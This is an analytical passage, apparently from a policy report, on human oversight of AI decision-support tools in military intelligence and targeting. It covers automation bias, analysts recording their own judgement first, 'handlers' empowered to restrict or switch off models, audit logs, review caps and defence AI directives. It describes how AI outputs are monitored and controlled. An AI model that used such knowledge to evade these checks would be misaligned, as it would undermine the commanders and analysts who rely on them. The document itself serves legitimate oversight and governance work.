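Displaying search coverage addresses a different failure, in which "none detected" becomes "none". The interface could attach the search record to each finding, so that an officer who copied the line about Site X into an estimate would also copy "twelve pictures, wooded ground, detector finds about one launcher in ten there". The general evidence for coverage displays isn't encouraging. Drew and Williams (2017) reported in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* that showing people where they had already looked didn't improve their search. The display may be more useful to a commander, who has no other way of knowing where a machine has looked, but designers would need to test this.

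How to run such a test is disputed. Dstl found formal experiments with analysts less helpful than it had hoped, because few analysts are free to take part and the right answer is often unknown. It recommends letting users help choose the measures, watching them work on real problems, and giving them the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, before and after they start using a tool. It also warns that although AI can shorten decisions from weeks to minutes, people spend some of the saved time working out how the software reached its answer. Analysts told Dstl that working with some systems felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". If an agency ignores such complaints, its analysts may stop using the tool and any checks built into it.

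### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Asking analysts to record their own view before they see the software's answer should protect them from anchoring on it. It also lets the agency count how often analysts abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this procedure and two others that make people think before accepting advice: a delay before the answer appears, and a button they must press to see it. The 199 participants decided how to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals, with help from an AI. They relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were shown the answer and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance the most, so an agency that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably choose one that does less to prevent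 it.

Experts can also become too attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The West Point cadets also gave their own answers first, and still followed the AI in about one in 12 of the cases where it was wrong.

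Judging first therefore makes sense when the machine is no better than the analyst or when its errors are especially harmful. It does nothing about items below the cut-off, because analysts never see them. Since it can double the work, an agency might use it for every major assessment but only one in 20 routine detections. In the million-item example, that sample would be about 500 items, enough to measure how strongly the software influences analysts.

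### AI training and humans as handlers

Ellison argues that analysts don't need to learn how to build or run AI tools, but do need to understand what kind of output they are reading. Some software speeds up work that analysts could do themselves, such as counting trucks, and they can check the result. Other software finds patterns that no analyst would have found, and those patterns take more knowledge to evaluate. He also warns that people examine a result less carefully when it matches what they expected. His essay argues for training analysts but doesn't test a training course.

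Some experimental evidence supports letting people see the machine fail during training. For *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although they still didn't check everything. The experiment was small, but it suggests that practice with a tool that is sometimes wrong prepares people better than a lecture on automation bias.

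In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as "handlers" rather than users. Wood compares them to soldiers, who trust military dogs without understanding how dogs think because they have trained with them and know when the dogs are likely to misbehave. Handlers would take part in the system's training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, could halt a strike, and would answer for the outcome. Afterwards, they would help diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining.

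Wood acknowledges that the analogy with dogs fails in several ways. Networked software can repeat one mistake on many platforms at once, which a dog can't do. Software also fails because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference rather than fear or excitement. Handlers can also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood only sketches the approach, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

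The proposal works best for visible errors, like those that led operators in the Scarlet Dragon exercises to switch algorithms off. Handlers don't see what a filter misses, so they could work with one for years and become confident in a mistaken sense of its limits. Planted test items could give them experience of these misses. Handlers also need time with a stable system, which they would not get under the Pentagon's 30-day schedule for new models. Maven has more than 100,000 users, who can't all help to train it. It would be more realistic to give each model a small group of handlers with the authority to restrict it or switch it off.

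### Dissent, workload and logs

Pfaff, whose argument about framing appeared earlier, makes five recommendations to intelligence leaders:

1. Label which parts of a product came from AI, and describe the prompts that produced them.
2. Require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques, to keep human thinking at the centre.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that the tools don't all push analysts towards the same answer.
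4. Train analysts to recognise AI's errors, biases and overconfidence.
5. Use audit logs, validation steps and reviews after the event to find out when AI contributed to a wrong assessment.

The labels would be easy to apply to a paragraph that a model wrote, but much harder to apply to an idea that an analyst took from a model and developed. Recording the prompts and answers is more useful, since a reviewer could see that the model had offered two explanations and that the analyst never considered a third. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models make some of the same errors, which weakens the advice to use several models. Reviews that begin with a known mistake will find few errors of omission, because most of those never become known, so the audits would also have to include discarded items.

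Research favours protecting people who really disagree over appointing someone to argue the other side. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a sincere minority stimulated more original thinking in a group than an assigned devil's advocate did. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its prevailing view, but it did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023. An officer who doubts the line about Site X needs a way to pause that one item without stopping the whole plan, and a written reply from whoever overrules the objection. It would also help if headquarters didn't count the pause when measuring the officer's speed.

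Objections and other checks take time, so an agency needs to limit how many items each person reviews. American law sets such a limit for cervical smears. A screener may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, which leaves just under five minutes for each slide. If a targeting cell used the same rule, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example could approve no more than the 1,200 items a day they had time to check properly. If the software proposed 10,000 items, the commander would have to add reviewers, drop items or openly accept a weaker check. The limit would prevent a headquarters from describing a glance as a review, though it wouldn't ensure that reviewers used their time well.

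Logs can show whether they did. According to Oliverio, Chapa, the ethicist who testified in September 2026, told lawmakers that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A useful log would therefore record at the time the model version, the cut-off, the ranked list as the person saw it, the scores of discarded items, the date of each source, the time the person spent and any change they made. Investigators could use such records to establish whether Maven had influenced a particular strike in Somalia, or how long Israeli officers really spent on each name from Lavender.

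A log can't prevent a failure the first time it happens, and it can do harm if managers use it to rank staff. Analysts might leave an item open on screen to look thorough, or avoid recording doubts. Dstl advises organisations to promise analysts that a study of their workload isn't a review of their performance, and to keep that promise strictly. It would make sense to keep logs out of performance reviews too, except where there is evidence of misconduct.

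### What the rules require

Few of these checks are compulsory. Besides defining likelihood words, Directive 203 requires American analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also requires agencies to evaluate their finished products and give analysts someone to approach with concerns about standards. A detector is part of an analyst's method, so a report that relied on one should explain the detector's limits. But the directive governs what analysts write. It sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require anyone to check what the detector discarded.

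The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A guided missile can therefore meet every requirement of the directive and hit the building it was aimed at, even though no comparable rule covers the software that recommended the building as a target. The general law of war still applies to the people who approve the strike.

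The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, covers decision-support systems. It calls for auditable methods and data, testing throughout a system's life, and training that reduces the risk of automation bias. Of these documents, it comes closest to listing the checks in this section, but it isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspectors.

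Britain's defence ministry also applies its policy to AI in general. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) includes principles on human responsibility, understanding, reliability and reducing bias, and a later directive, JSP 936, sets out how the ministry's organisations must apply them. Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, calls it the right policy but says that doctrine doesn't yet set the standard a soldier must meet when AI makes a targeting recommendation. Principles such as "understanding" have the same weakness, because an officer can't tell from them whether five minutes with one picture is enough.

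In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It also set a 120-day deadline for an AI curriculum and standard testing methods. It kept commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

Commentators disagree about what the memorandum means. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare reads the memorandum and an executive order on AI security together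 as a more cautious stance. The text partly supports each reading, and the testing methods will matter more than the tone. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it, and an agency that never samples what its filter discards can't monitor one of the filter's main outcomes.

Congress has considered closing the gap for decision support. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The committee's version also includes a programme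 for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. The Pentagon's weapons rules would then apply, but an intelligence filter that also serves diplomats would be hard to classify.

Section 6602 of the 2026 defence act separately requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs and to document its capabilities and limitations, according to ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned on the bill. This requirement could become the legal basis for seeding and audits if agencies measure performance on the items their software rejects as well as on those it flags.

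### When delay costs lives

The strongest objection to these checks is that slow decisions kill people too. A launcher may fire while analysts are still checking it, and an ambulance may wait while a headquarters argues about a route. Four patients in the hard-stop trial had to wait for treatment they needed. William Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty will be loosening restrictions in time as the software improves. A rule written for an older model could also delay the use of software that finds civilians near a target more reliably than people do.

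Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the target. Suppose 1% of the entries for 1,000 fixed buildings are wrong, and a five-minute check of each entry catches 80% of the errors. The checks prevent eight wrongful strikes and take 20 people about four hours each, which they can spend before the campaign begins. For a ballistic missile that will land in three minutes, the same check is useless. A mobile launcher is in between, since it may leave during the five minutes but may also turn out to be a decoy or a fuel truck.

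Most of the checks take staff time but don't delay the decision. Agencies can seed detectors with test items, audit what machines discard, run second models, train handlers and connect databases before a crisis, and computers can keep logs during one without slowing anyone down. Urgency is therefore a weak objection to these checks, although they still compete for money and analysts. Hard stops are also workable for fixed targets, if staff can override them and each override is recorded. Analysts can still make their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer on major assessments and a sample of routine items.

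Air defence crews don't have time to review each shot fully, so the protection has to come from decisions that people make in advance. Before the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot commanders knew that friendly aircraft would far outnumber Iraqi missiles, and they could have limited automatic fire to the kinds of attack that left no time for a person to respond.
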